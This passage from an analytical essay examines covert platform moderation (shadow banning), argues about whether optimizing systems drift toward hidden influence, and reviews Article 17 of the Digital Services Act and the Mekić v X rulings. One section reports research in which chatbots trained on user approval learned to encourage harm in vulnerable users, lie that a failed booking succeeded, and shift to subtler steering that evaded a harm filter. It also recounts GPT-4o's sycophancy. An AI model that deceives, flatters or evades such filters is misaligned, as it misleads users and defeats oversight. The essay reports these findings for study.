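Roberts reports online experiments in which people were less likely to support censorship after experiencing it. In surveys in China, people who had lost a post reported anger more often than fear. People who experience censorship both lose the information and learn that somebody withheld it, and these results can't separate the effects of the two. The Nextdoor trials by Grüning and Katsaros can't separate them either, because they didn't vary who knew about the filter.

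A platform could tell only some authors that it had reduced their posts' reach, to see whether notice improves their behaviour. If it also counted appeals, new accounts, public complaints and departures, the experiment could settle much of this too. None of the studies above did this.

### How much resistance does noticing add?

The claim that people resist suppression more when they notice it is partly true by definition, because they can't appeal or campaign against a decision they've never heard of. In practice, people who do know about suppression don't seem to resist it very often. Most Chinese internet users who knew about the firewall didn't bypass it, and attention to most banned influencers fell.

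The claim is strongest for disapproval. Learning about censorship appears to make people like it less, though the effect in the EU experiment was small and uncertain. The claim is weakest for attention, which normally falls after an open ban, except for a few days or when the material is obscure and still easy to get. Evasion depends on people losing something they value, and they can evade a block without caring who imposed it or why.

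Hiding suppression also carries a risk, because people who discover it may be angry about both the suppression and the concealment, as happened with Trafigura. No study cited here measures how often this happens. A censor choosing between an open measure and a hidden one would have to compare that risk with the low rate of resistance to measures it announces.

On a large platform, even a low appeal rate produces many appeals. If Facebook had received one appeal for every thousand of its 167 million COVID-19 reductions, it would have had 167,000 appeals. That number might be enough to lead a system penalized for appeals to select measures nobody notices.

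## Whether optimizing systems favour covert influence

Suppose a platform wants fewer people to see posts about miracle cures and tests two versions of the same penalty. In one, authors get a message explaining the penalty and a button to appeal, while in the other they get neither. Both cut views by about the same amount, but the first also brings appeals that staff must read, some angry posts and a few closed accounts. If the company keeps whichever version scores better on its usual measures, it will keep the silent one, even if nobody on the team wanted secrecy.

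This is an example of a more general argument that optimizing systems drift towards covert influence, meaning influence whose targets are unaware of it or of how it works. The argument has four premises:

1. The system's objective registers resistance as a cost.
2. People resist only what they notice.
3. Covert means achieve most of the effect that open means would.
4. People rarely detect covert means.

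If all four are true, covert actions will tend to score better than open ones, and a system that selects actions by score will choose them more often. That would apply to an executive who plans covert influence, a team that only compares test results, and a trained model with no plans.

### When the covert option pays

An invented example shows how much depends on the chance of detection. An open action gains the system 10 units of its objective, but has a 0.4 chance of provoking resistance that reduces the total by 15. A covert action gains only 7 units and has a 0.05 chance of discovery. Discovery reduces the total by 40, because people are also angry about the concealment.

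open: 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 4

covert: 7 − 0.05 × 40 = 5

The covert action is slightly better on average. The open action becomes better if the chance of discovery rises above 0.075 (about one in 13), if the chance of resistance to the open action falls below one in three, or if the covert action achieves less than 6. People often put up with suppression they know about, so a 0.4 chance of resistance may be too high for many real measures.

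The timing of discovery could matter more than any of these numbers. Suppose the company judges both actions after a two-week test, and people usually take a year to discover a covert measure. Complaints about the open action arrive within days, so the test counts them and the action scores 4. The covert action scores 7 because the test ends before anyone finds out. It would still score 7 if the true chance of discovery were 0.2, although its real average payoff would then be −1. If detection is slow, a system that optimizes for short-term results may therefore choose covert measures that hurt the company, even when detection isn't rare.

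### Where each premise can fail

Whether resistance counts against a penalty depends on who resists and which part of the system evaluates the penalty. X's published ranking formula subtracts points when the model predicts that a reader will mute, block or report. But readers can't report a post that was left out of their feed, and the formula has no term for an author's appeal. The formula therefore doesn't directly favour silent penalties over announced ones. Appeals do cost the company money, so any pressure to use silent penalties has to come from the people who decide which penalties to keep and the tests they use.

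An objective can also favour openness. Facebook's deletions with warnings seem to have reduced later violations, so a team that counted violations over the following month would have a reason to notify authors. A large enough fine for secret demotion would have the same effect.

Most people would want a platform to avoid some of the resistance that secrecy helps it avoid, so a drift towards secrecy isn't necessarily harmful. Nicholas gives the example of such resistance from a troll who tries every misspelling of a sexist slur to find one that gets past the filter.

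The second premise holds for appeals and protests, but people can react to an effect without knowing its cause. An author whose posts keep getting little attention may leave the platform without suspecting a penalty. Pryor wanted trolls to leave this way, but a platform that depends on its authors is harmed when they leave, and secrecy doesn't prevent that. People can also resent penalties that don't exist, and some of the users in Nicholas's survey who believed they had been shadow banned were probably wrong.

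How well a penalty works when it is hidden depends on its goal. A hidden penalty can keep a post from readers as effectively as an announced one, but it probably does less to change how authors behave.

Repeated use of covert influence makes detection more likely. If each of 20 independent uses has a 5% chance of exposing the practice, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Exposure can also start without a suspicious user. Outsiders learned of Twitter's account flags because of a hack and then a change of owner.

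### A model in which users suspect shadow bans

*Content Moderation with Shadowbanning* (Afrouz Hojati and Barrie Nault, University of Calgary, 2025) models part of the argument mathematically. In the model, users can resist only by staying away from the platform. The platform has no competitors and earns the same advertising income from every user, so its profit is proportional to its user base.

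Users differ in how extreme their posts are, from *x* = 0 for the mildest to *x* = 1 for the most extreme, and they are spread evenly along the scale. Each writes one post and gains *αx* from it, so extreme users enjoy posting more. Everyone gains *v* from reading but dislikes posts more extreme than their own. The total dislike comes to (1 − *x*²)/2. Without moderation, a user's utility is

*U*(*x*) = *αx* + *v* − (1 − *x*²)/2

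and the user joins if this is positive.

A platform that moderates chooses a threshold *y* and acts on every post above it. If it removes those posts, users at or below the threshold no longer have to read them, and their utility becomes

*αx* + *v* − (*y*² − *x*²)/2

Users above the threshold can't post and suffer a psychological cost *c*, which makes their utility *v* − *c*. Hojati and Nault assume that *c* is greater than *v*, so these users all leave.

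If the platform shadow bans instead, users don't know that it does. They share a belief *θ*, the probability they give to the platform using shadow bans, and they average over the two possibilities:

expected utility = (1 − *θ*) × utility without moderation + *θ* × utility with removal

In an example with *v* = 0.3, *α* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, only users above *x* = 0.46 join when there is no moderation, because extreme posts put off everyone milder. The user base is then about 54% of potential users. With removal, the platform does best with a threshold of √(2*v*), or about 0.77. Users below the threshold join and those above it leave, so the user base rises to about 77%.

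With shadow bans and *θ* = 0.3, the best threshold is much stricter, about 0.37. The mildest 37% of users join, and so do the most extreme 42%, who think other people will probably see their posts. Users in the middle stay away. The user base is 0.79, slightly larger than with removal, and more than half of those users write posts that nobody else can see.

The result changes a great deal with *θ*:

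| Users' belief *θ* | User base with shadow bans | Compared with removal (0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | Much smaller |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | Slightly larger |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Larger |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | Slightly larger |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | Equal |

In this example, shadow bans beat removal only when *θ* is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Yet Hojati and Nault state as a general result that shadow bans bring more profit than either removal or no moderation, except that profits are equal when users' suspicion is high. That can't be right when suspicion is low because, as they note, users who think shadow bans are impossible behave as if there were no moderation. In the example, the user base would then be 0.54, well below the 0.77 that removal achieves. The same problem arises at low enough *θ* whenever *α* is less than √(2*v*), which is exactly when removal pays.

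According to the online appendix to *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning*, Hojati and Nault based the general claim partly on a computer check of 2.8 million combinations of parameters, which they used for the difficult comparisons instead of deriving the result algebraically. The appendix gives the step between values as 0.2, but a step of 0.02 would produce about 2.8 million combinations if *α*, *c* and *θ* ran from 0 to 1 and *v* from 0 to 0.5. That grid would include the example with *θ* = 0.1, so the check probably contains a mistake, or the conditions for the claim are narrower than stated. The paper acknowledges an exception of this kind in a version of the model where extreme users are more suspicious than mild ones.

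With that correction, the model only partly supports the drift argument. Shadow bans attract the most users when people think there is about an even chance that the platform uses them. Mild users join because the platform may be hiding extreme posts, and extreme users join because those posts may still be visible. If users suspected nothing, the platform would do better to remove posts openly.

But this disadvantage of perfect secrecy comes from the model's assumption that users decide whether to join based only on what they believe, not on what they see. Real readers might enjoy a cleaner feed and stay without knowing why it was clean, so the model probably underestimates how well an unnoticed measure can work on them.

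The model also leaves out any penalty for getting caught, except in a two-period extension where shadow-banned users become more suspicious. If their suspicion rises enough, the platform may avoid shadow bans even when users start with low or moderate suspicion. This agrees with the payoff example, where a small rise in the chance of discovery reversed the choice.

With *θ* = 0.3, the platform also moderates more by hiding posts than it would by removing them. It hides everything above 0.37 but would remove only what was above 0.77. Removal drives away every user it affects, so the platform uses it sparingly. A measure that users can't be sure about harms the platform less, so the platform may use it on far more people.

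### Simulated shadow bans that look neutral

The drift argument concerns systems that choose covert means for their advantages. A system can also produce hard-to-detect influence when nothing in its objective rewards concealment. In *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, Chen and Zaman (2024) used a simulation to study how a platform could change its users' opinions only by hiding some posts from some followers.

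Each simulated user has an opinion between 0 and 1. When one user sees another's post, their opinion moves slightly towards the author's, unless the two already differ by more than 0.1. If *u* is the share of an author's posts that the platform hides from a particular follower, the follower's opinion changes at the rate

posts per day × (1 − *u*) × 0.003 × (author's opinion − follower's opinion)

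To raise the average opinion, the platform should hide posts from followers whose opinions are higher than the author's, since seeing them would lower those followers' opinions. Each day the algorithm finds the best set of connections to restrict by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers can handle even for very large networks.

Chen and Zaman ran the algorithm for a simulated year on two networks of 30,000 real Twitter users, one from discussion of the 2016 US presidential election and the other from discussion of the French Gilets Jaunes protests. The platform could hide an average of 5% of the posts passing along connections. Shadow banning raised the average opinion by 9% in the American network and 12% in the French one, compared with no shadow bans. When the aim was to spread opinions further apart, the variance of opinions rose by 40% and 60%,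 respectively.

The researchers then counted shadow-banned users on each side at the start of the simulation. In the American network, the objective was to move opinion towards Trump, yet Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to be shadow-banned. In the French network, the algorithm favoured the protesters' cause but shadow-banned their supporters at nearly three times the rate of their opponents.

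A smaller example in the paper shows why. Eleven people stand in a line, ordered by opinion, and each follows their neighbours. To raise the average opinion, the platform blocks every post to the neighbour with the higher opinion and allows every post to the neighbour with the lower one. This shadow bans ten of the eleven people, on both sides of the middle, even though the policy only pushes opinion upward. The bias becomes visible when someone checks which posts the platform hid from whom.

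The shadow banning looks neutral partly because Chen and Zaman measure it crudely. They count a user as shadow banned if the platform hides any of that user's posts from even one follower, so a user hidden from one follower in a thousand counts the same as one hidden from all of them. Counting the views lost on each side might have revealed more of the bias.

The policy would also be hard to carry out. The platform would have to know every user's opinion and treat each pair of users separately. Hiding a small share of posts on each connection had very little effect. To move opinions, the algorithm had to hide more than half the posts on the connections that mattered most, and a follower might notice seeing fewer posts from a friend.

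The simulation shows that a biased policy can pass a plausible test for bias without anyone designing it to do so. The simulated opinion changes depend on assumptions about persuasion, so we can't use them to estimate how far a real platform could shift its users' views.

### Incentive, intent and covertness in trained systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive, intent, covertness and harm, which are easy to conflate in the drift argument. A system has an incentive to do something if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if it behaves as though it were planning how an action will affect an objective, even if it is not conscious. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The paper treats harm separately because some hidden influence, such as a well-chosen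 default on a form, may benefit people.

The four premises establish an incentive at most. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may not act on an incentive, because it has too little data or ability, or because training settled on another strategy that worked well enough. An optimizer can't select a covert method it never tries, so the argument also has to assume that the system explores covert methods.

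A system can come to favour covert influence without anyone intending it. Companies repeatedly retrain their systems, adjust the settings and keep the versions that perform best. Carroll and colleagues point out that this process might favour long-term manipulation even if each model only predicts what someone will click next. They add that such slow influence would be harder to detect than clickbait, which recommender companies eventually had to demote.

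Covertness is hard to measure even in an experiment. People may be wrong about what a system is doing, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

The best test of whether training can find such methods is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

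In one task, the simulated users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. At first, every user approved when the chatbot encouraged it, and the chatbot learned to do so. The researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way, with background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The rest rewarded sensible advice. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% and gave suitable advice to almost everyone else.

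Ordinary users' disapproval acted as resistance, and training moved the harmful behaviour to people who wouldn't object. That supports the first premise, but the method differs from the one in the drift argument because the chatbot influenced people who welcomed it, rather than hiding its influence from people who would have resisted. The behaviour was hidden mainly from anyone judging the chatbot by its average conduct, and its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were about the same as before.

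Another task comes closer to the drift argument. A simulated user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When the researchers added a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped learning to lie and learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

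Because the filter caught only obvious deception, training reinforced the subtler deception it missed, even though subtlety was not part of the objective. This is the same mechanism as in the drift argument, with a filter in place of people who complain.

Filtering did reduce harmful behaviour in some of the other tasks, so it doesn't always backfire. The study used simulated ratings rather than real people, so its results depend on how realistic those ratings were. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a model can learn to target vulnerable people even if very few exist. They saw similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Training became unstable when they tried longer conversations of up to ten turns, so the study provides little evidence about the slow manipulation that Carroll and colleagues had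 worried about.

Experiments with people have since begun to measure models' methods of influence separately from their effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested models in conversations about public policy, finance and health with participants in Britain, the United States and India. It distinguishes a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics) from its efficacy (how much it changes what people believe and do). If training made influence more covert, efficacy might rise while the rate of recognisable tactics stayed level or fell.

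### When shoppers know about the persuasion

The second, third and fourth premises are claims about people, so simulated users can't settle them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested all three in a shopping task. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a free book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

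To calculate the detection scores in the table, the study took the books each person named as promoted, found the share that were actually sponsored, and averaged those shares across people. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
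| Chatbot that persuaded, with no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuaded and concealed it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The results support the claim that people rarely detect covert influence. Only 14.6% of people who used the concealing chatbot reported any bias. Even when sponsored books were labelled, the detection score was 35.1%, though some people may not have considered an openly sponsored book evidence of bias.

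Making people more aware of the influence did little to help them resist it. The warning and labels roughly doubled detection but lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues had predicted a larger effect.

Concealment, however, made the chatbot much less persuasive. The labelled chatbot exceeded the 20% expected by chance by 35.5 percentage points and the concealing one by 20.7, a little under 60% as much. A system optimized only for sales of sponsored books would therefore favour open persuasion. Concealment would be worthwhile only if resistance to the open version cost the seller at least as much as losing about 15 sales per 100 shoppers.

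People also reacted no more strongly when they learned of concealed persuasion than when they learned of the open kind. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen labels from the start.

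These results count against the drift argument in this setting, but the stakes were low. People were choosing a free book, which matters less than discovering that a platform has hidden your posts for a year, and they learned the truth from researchers rather than by catching a company. The chatbots were also told to conceal their aim, whereas training might produce ways of concealing persuasion that weaken it less.

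### ChatGPT's flattery and other evidence from deployment

The best-known case in a public product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

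Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' ratings. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

People complained about the tone of a ChatGPT update, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), and OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April. In this case, optimizing for approval produced influence that many people noticed within days, whereas the drift argument would lead us to expect influence that was harder to see.

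But the case supports part of the argument. The ratings did not reflect the resistance that followed, so they did not steer the system away from provoking it. OpenAI recognised the problem only after the complaints became public, and then promised to test future models for sycophancy. If those tests detect only obvious flattery, they could favour subtler flattery, as the filter in the booking task favoured subtle steering over lies. There is no evidence that this has happened at OpenAI.

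This case also came to light because people noticed it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A change too slight for any of them to complain about could still have had a large total effect, and would probably have passed the same tests.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for less obvious influence that could lead people to form distorted beliefs, make judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got more thumbs-up than average.

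In such cases, an objective based on immediate approval would reward the influence rather than penalize it. Some people regretted it later, for instance after sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, but by then the rating could no longer reflect this. The two-week test in the payoff example similarly ended before the harm appeared.

Much of this influence was open, though, since people often asked Claude what to say and could see that it was telling them. The data are also observational, so they can't show whether training on approval caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in the feedback data over the year to late 2025, but were unsure why.

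There is no public record of an optimizing system on social media moving from open penalties to hidden reductions in reach because people resisted the open ones. Gillespie's contacts at the platforms said that reducing a post's reach was politically safer than removing it, but they were describing a deliberate choice by the platforms. Inertia is a simpler explanation for why users are not told, since penalties in a ranked feed stay hidden unless somebody builds a notification system.

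X has sometimes moved towards openness instead, with its restricted-reach labels and its Under the Hood tool. Suspicion of secret penalties had itself become a problem for X, and openness was one way to reduce it. To tell whether a company's penalties are covert because of drift, deliberate choice or inertia, someone would have to know which versions the company tested, whether any of them notified authors, and which result decided the version it used.

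## Why hidden reduction is harder to contest

A company's records may show why it chose to hide a penalty, but the post's author can't read them. To hold a platform to account for a restriction, someone has to know that the platform applied it and then find out why. They also need someone, inside or outside the company, who can overturn the decision and provide a remedy. Each step depends on the one before, so even a good appeals procedure can't help an author who never hears of the penalty.

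### From the penalty to a remedy

Most complaints about moderation concern missing reasons, as when a platform deletes a post and cites a vague rule or none. Leerssen treats secret sanctions as a separate and worse problem. An author whose post is removed without explanation can still complain, call a journalist or point to similar posts that stayed up. If the platform secretly demotes the post instead, neither the author nor anyone else knows there is anything to complain about.

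| Step | Removal without a message | Reduction without a message | Reduction with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | The author or a reader finds the post missing | Views are low, for any of many reasons | The author reads about it |
| Learning the reason | The author can ask about a definite event | The platform can reply in generalities and confirm nothing | The message names the rule |
| Contesting | The author can appeal or sue | The author has no known decision to appeal against | The author can appeal or sue |
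| Remedy | The platform can restore the post | The penalty may end before anyone discovers it | The platform can lift the penalty |

Even when a platform tells an author that it has reduced a post's reach, the harm is hard to remedy. Lifting the penalty after a month doesn't bring back the people who would have read the post in its first hours. Nobody can calculate how many there were, so an author seeking compensation would struggle to name an amount.

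YouTube's restrictions on advertising revenue show what can happen when people learn about a sanction. The company had made some videos ineligible for a share of this revenue, but creators usually couldn't tell which ones because their payment statements didn't list revenue by video. In 2018, YouTube began to show each video's status. Creators then saw what they considered inconsistency and discrimination in its decisions. Some criticised YouTube publicly, and others moved to rival platforms or asked their audiences for donations. This is one of the few cases in which a platform made a hidden sanction visible, though creators who lose income have more reason to fight than someone who loses a few hundred views.

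Leerssen also describes a "reverse proportionality" in how platforms use reduction, which they present as the milder measure for posts that fall short of breaking a rule. Classifications of these posts are the most debatable, so an appeal would be most useful here, yet reduction is the hardest measure to appeal. Classifiers also make plain mistakes, as when Facebook's software once labeled a picture of onions overtly sexual because of how they were arranged.

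### Two arguments against hidden moderation

In an essay on the Blog of the APA, Étienne Brown asks whether hidden moderation wrongs a post's author, and then whether it wrongs everyone else.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people subject to power have a right to explanation, based on their interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to understand the rules that apply to them, and how others apply those rules, so that they can comply and can challenge mistakes. An author who doesn't know about a penalty can't change their posts to comply with the rule or challenge the penalty if it was a mistake.

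Vredenburgh's right to an explanation holds only if explaining doesn't impose an unreasonable burden. Brown replies that a platform's staff can typically look up the history of measures applied to a post, so the company could show it to users too. Notifying users would then take little work, but handling appeals may still take a lot. X reported about 21 million actions against breaches of its own rules in half a year. If users appealed 1% of them, X would have around 210,000 appeals to decide.

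Some philosophers doubt that there is a right to explanation, because they consider it superfluous or unattainable, or think there are better ways to secure what it is supposed to protect. Even on Vredenburgh's account, the right applies only to institutions that people can't reasonably avoid. Brown thinks large platforms probably qualify, because they distribute attention and a politician would struggle to win office without them. This argument is more convincing for a candidate or a journalist than for someone who posts holiday photographs, and it hardly applies to a small forum with a dozen competitors.

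Brown isn't persuaded that these objections succeed, but he sets the argument aside and offers another that doesn't depend on authors' rights:

1. Citizens of a democracy have a moral duty to help make its institutions just.
2. Anyone who willingly creates, and benefits from, a situation that makes this duty harder to fulfil wrongs those citizens.
3. Hidden moderation makes the duty harder to fulfil, because people can't tell whether platforms give political speakers a fair chance to be heard.
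4. Platforms that practise hidden moderation therefore wrong citizens, including those who have never opened an account.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which may be too broad. A company that keeps its salaries secret also makes injustice harder to find and benefits from doing so. Many people would say that the company should publish some pay figures, but not that it wrongs every citizen by keeping each salary private. Brown needs to explain how much an institution has to reveal, and his best answer is probably to appeal to the size of the platforms' influence on politics.

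The argument also supports public statistics more than individual notice. Citizens need comparisons between groups to find out whether a platform suppresses one political group more than another, and a message to each author doesn't provide them. Brown accepts that it might be enough for companies to publish their internal research. But he doubts that they would do the right research, particularly on minorities during Trump's second administration, so he prefers to let all users see the moderation history of a given post or account. Users could then compare their treatment with other people's. However, a public history would also show everyone that a platform had judged somebody's post to be close to hate speech, perhaps wrongly, and some authors would find that worse than quietly losing readers.

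### Suspicions that nobody can settle

Secrecy also makes false accusations harder to disprove. American conservatives have long accused platforms of censoring them unfairly, and Brown thinks there is some evidence that they are wrong. He argues that good public data on what happened to conservative and progressive posts would let people settle the dispute, or at least answer a doubtful accusation with statistics. Pro-Palestinian activists make similar accusations against Instagram. Journalists at The Markup found no evidence that Instagram suppressed or flagged their war images more often than those of pro-Israel users, but only Meta has the data to rule it out.

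A platform that doesn't announce its penalties also can't use its silence to reassure anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that penalties cause 5% of all sudden falls in views. An author whose views have just collapsed has received no message. If the platform never sends messages, their absence is no evidence, and the chance of a penalty is still 5%. If it tells 98% of the people it penalises, the chance becomes

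(0.05 × 0.02) ÷ (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95) ≈ 0.1%

The author could then be fairly sure that the audience had lost interest. This works only if people believe the platform's 98% figure, and they will be less inclined to believe a company that has issued narrowly worded denials of shadow banning.

Leerssen doesn't expect notice to end the suspicions, because an author's reach can also fall sharply without any penalty. But if someone accused a platform of penalising a particular post, the records would at least show whether it had.

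### The case for keeping quiet

Platforms defend secrecy mainly by arguing that notifying users teaches them to evade moderation. A spammer can post fifty versions of an advertisement, see which ones trigger a notice, and easily learn what the classifier looks for. Brown adds that notice could sometimes put people in danger. For example, if a 40-year-old has repeatedly tried to befriend 14-year-olds on a platform, telling him that his account has been restricted seems like a bad idea.

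Leerssen describes the disagreement as one between two models of moderation. The first treats moderation as rule-bound administration, in which a platform, like a public authority, should publish its rules, apply them consistently, and give the people it sanctions reasons and a chance to appeal. The second treats moderation as a security conflict with adversaries who will use anything the platform tells them, so explaining its methods publicly is as unwise as publishing the settings of a burglar alarm.

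Each model fits some users, but the platform decides who counts as an adversary. When a campaigner rewords a post to avoid a penalty, the platform can call it compliance or "gaming the system". Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to spammers. Facebook ran a secret programme, XCheck, that exempted prominent accounts from its ordinary moderation to avoid mistakes that might cause a scandal. Leerssen therefore advises some scepticism about platforms' security claims, since outsiders have had almost no way to test them.

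The security argument also has a practical weakness. A professional spammer can easily check from a second account whether posts still appear in search, while an ordinary user is unlikely to think of it. Secret delisting may therefore deceive ordinary users more often than spammers. The argument is stronger for secret downranking, which is harder to check.

Nicholas, who surveyed users about shadow bans, would permit secrecy in a narrow set of circumstances and require platforms to publish those circumstances. This requirement is sensible and has little downside, because spammers already know that platforms restrict spam. It would also let the public object if any of the circumstances were too broad.

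But the exception doesn't protect people the platform misclassifies. If a spam classifier restricts a million accounts and is right about 99% of them, 10,000 ordinary users get a secret penalty, and they most need to know about it. The Reddit user who spent about a year writing comments that nobody could see was in this position. A secrecy exception would be safer if hidden penalties expired after a few weeks unless a person reviewed them, or if the platform notified users after a delay. Waiting a month would make trial and error very slow for spammers, but users penalized by mistake would still find out what had happened.

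Leerssen suggests separating notice from explanation and appeal. A platform could tell someone about a restriction without revealing what triggered it. This would help where the danger is that people will learn how a classifier works, but not against Michael Pryor's trolls, who would react to learning of the ban.

### Article 17 of the Digital Services Act

EU law comes down firmly on the side of notice. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which has bound the largest platforms since August 2023, requires a hosting service to send the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts content as illegal or contrary to its terms. The article lists demotion by name, next to removal and the disabling of access. It also covers payments and the suspension of accounts. The statement has to tell the user:

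- what the platform did, and for how long if the measure is temporary
- which law or contractual term it relied on, and why the content breaks it
- which facts it considered, including whether it acted on somebody's report
- whether software detected the content or made the decision
- how to challenge the decision

The platform must send this by the time the restriction starts. Article 20 gives users of all but the smallest platforms at least six months to complain to the company free of charge, and the company can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. They can also go to court. On paper, then, users can find out about a restriction and seek a remedy.

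Leerssen reads Article 17 as a general ban on shadow banning with a few exceptions. A platform doesn't have to give its own statement of reasons if it lacks the user's contact details or is carrying out an authority's order against illegal content. The exception that matters most for secrecy covers "deceptive high-volume commercial content" and is meant for advertising spam.

The word "deceptive" makes that exception much narrower. A platform that restricts ten thousand truthful advertisements for the same shoes has to notify whoever posted them, even though the advertisements are spam. It also has to notify the operators of political spam campaigns, and Brown's 40-year-old if it restricts the visibility of something he has posted. An earlier EU regulation, which protects businesses that sell through platforms, lets platforms keep restrictions secret from users who have repeatedly broken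 the rules. Leerssen thinks future exceptions could take account of who the user is, how new the account is and which rule the platform is enforcing. An exception for repeat offenders could also cover ordinary people, because some platforms impose severe sanctions after three violations in a few months.

Article 17 also applies only when a platform restricts content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. It doesn't apply when a ranking model predicts that readers won't be interested, or when the company changes how much a like counts in ranking. When Meta moved borderline posts from a list of demotions to "a personalized ranking approach", it may have also moved them outside Article 17, although a court could decide that a penalty that varies by reader still counts as a restriction.

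### Mekić v X

The first court ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 came from Amsterdam and concerned Danny Mekić, a doctoral researcher and privacy activist. He had about 20,000 followers on X and paid for X Premium. According to Universiteit Leiden (2025), he had published an opinion piece in the newspaper de Volkskrant arguing that a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse would enable mass surveillance. On 11 October 2023 he posted on X about the proposal, accusing the European Commission of spreading misleading information. The post linked to a news article containing the term "child porn", according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. X's software associated the post with child sexual exploitation, and his account disappeared from search suggestions.

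Mekić learned of the restriction from other users who couldn't find his account, not from X. The case note *Shadowbanned on X* (2024) records that he asked X on 13 October whether it had banned him from search, and that X replied two days later that it was reviewing his request. On 14 November, X sent him a general explanation of how its automated systems handle posts associated with child exploitation. It did not confirm until 12 January 2024 that his post of 11 October had triggered a restriction, which it had lifted after a review.

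By then he had started two legal proceedings. One was a small claim about the Digital Services Act and his contract with X, and the other was a request for his personal data. He represented himself in both.

In the small claim, X argued that appearing in search was not an essential part of its service and that its terms let it limit access to features. The court held on 5 July 2024 that a company can't reserve the right to suspend a consumer's paid service without a valid reason (Leerssen, 2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*). The court also noted that Mekić's followers were a tiny fraction of X's 64 million or so users, so being findable by everyone else mattered.

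The court ruled that delisting an account from search suggestions restricts its visibility under Article 17, and that X's first two replies were too vague to count as a statement of reasons. X had to give its reasons without being asked. The company objected that explaining every measure would be disproportionate, but the court rejected this because the article contains no general exception of that kind.

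According to Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, the court also found that X had failed to provide a proper point of contact, and ordered it to do so. But it refused to order X to comply with Article 17, because X had by then explained the restriction and hadn't imposed another. Mekić received the $1.87 in compensation he had asked for, the share of his subscription fee for the time he was missing from search.

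On 4 July 2024, the day before, the same court had ruled on his request for data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, after a hearing that April. The order, *Beschikking van 4 juli 2024* (2024), required X to give him information about the automated decision, the labels and reputation scores attached to his account, and his entries in Guano, X's internal log of moderation measures. If X didn't comply within a month, it would owe €4,000 a day.

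In August 2024, X offered some of the information on condition that Mekić sign a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused. X then asked the court to cancel or reduce the penalty payments, saying it had done everything it could. In March 2025 the court found that X was able to comply and had chosen to provide only limited information. Mekić had told X that he wouldn't collect the money for the time being, and the court declined to raise the daily amount.

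X also appealed against the order itself and lost most of the appeal on 14 April 2026. Mekić had received only about 10% of the data that X held on him, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). X had blacked out large parts of the Guano notes it released, claiming that they contained trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the originals section by section, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026).

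| What X wanted to withhold | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Labels marking content as unsuitable for work | Disclose: X couldn't explain how showing them to this user would help anyone evade its systems |
| Labels from the advertising system | Disclose: they show a level of reliability, not how the system works |
| Spam-filter labels | Disclose: they are few and partly out of date |
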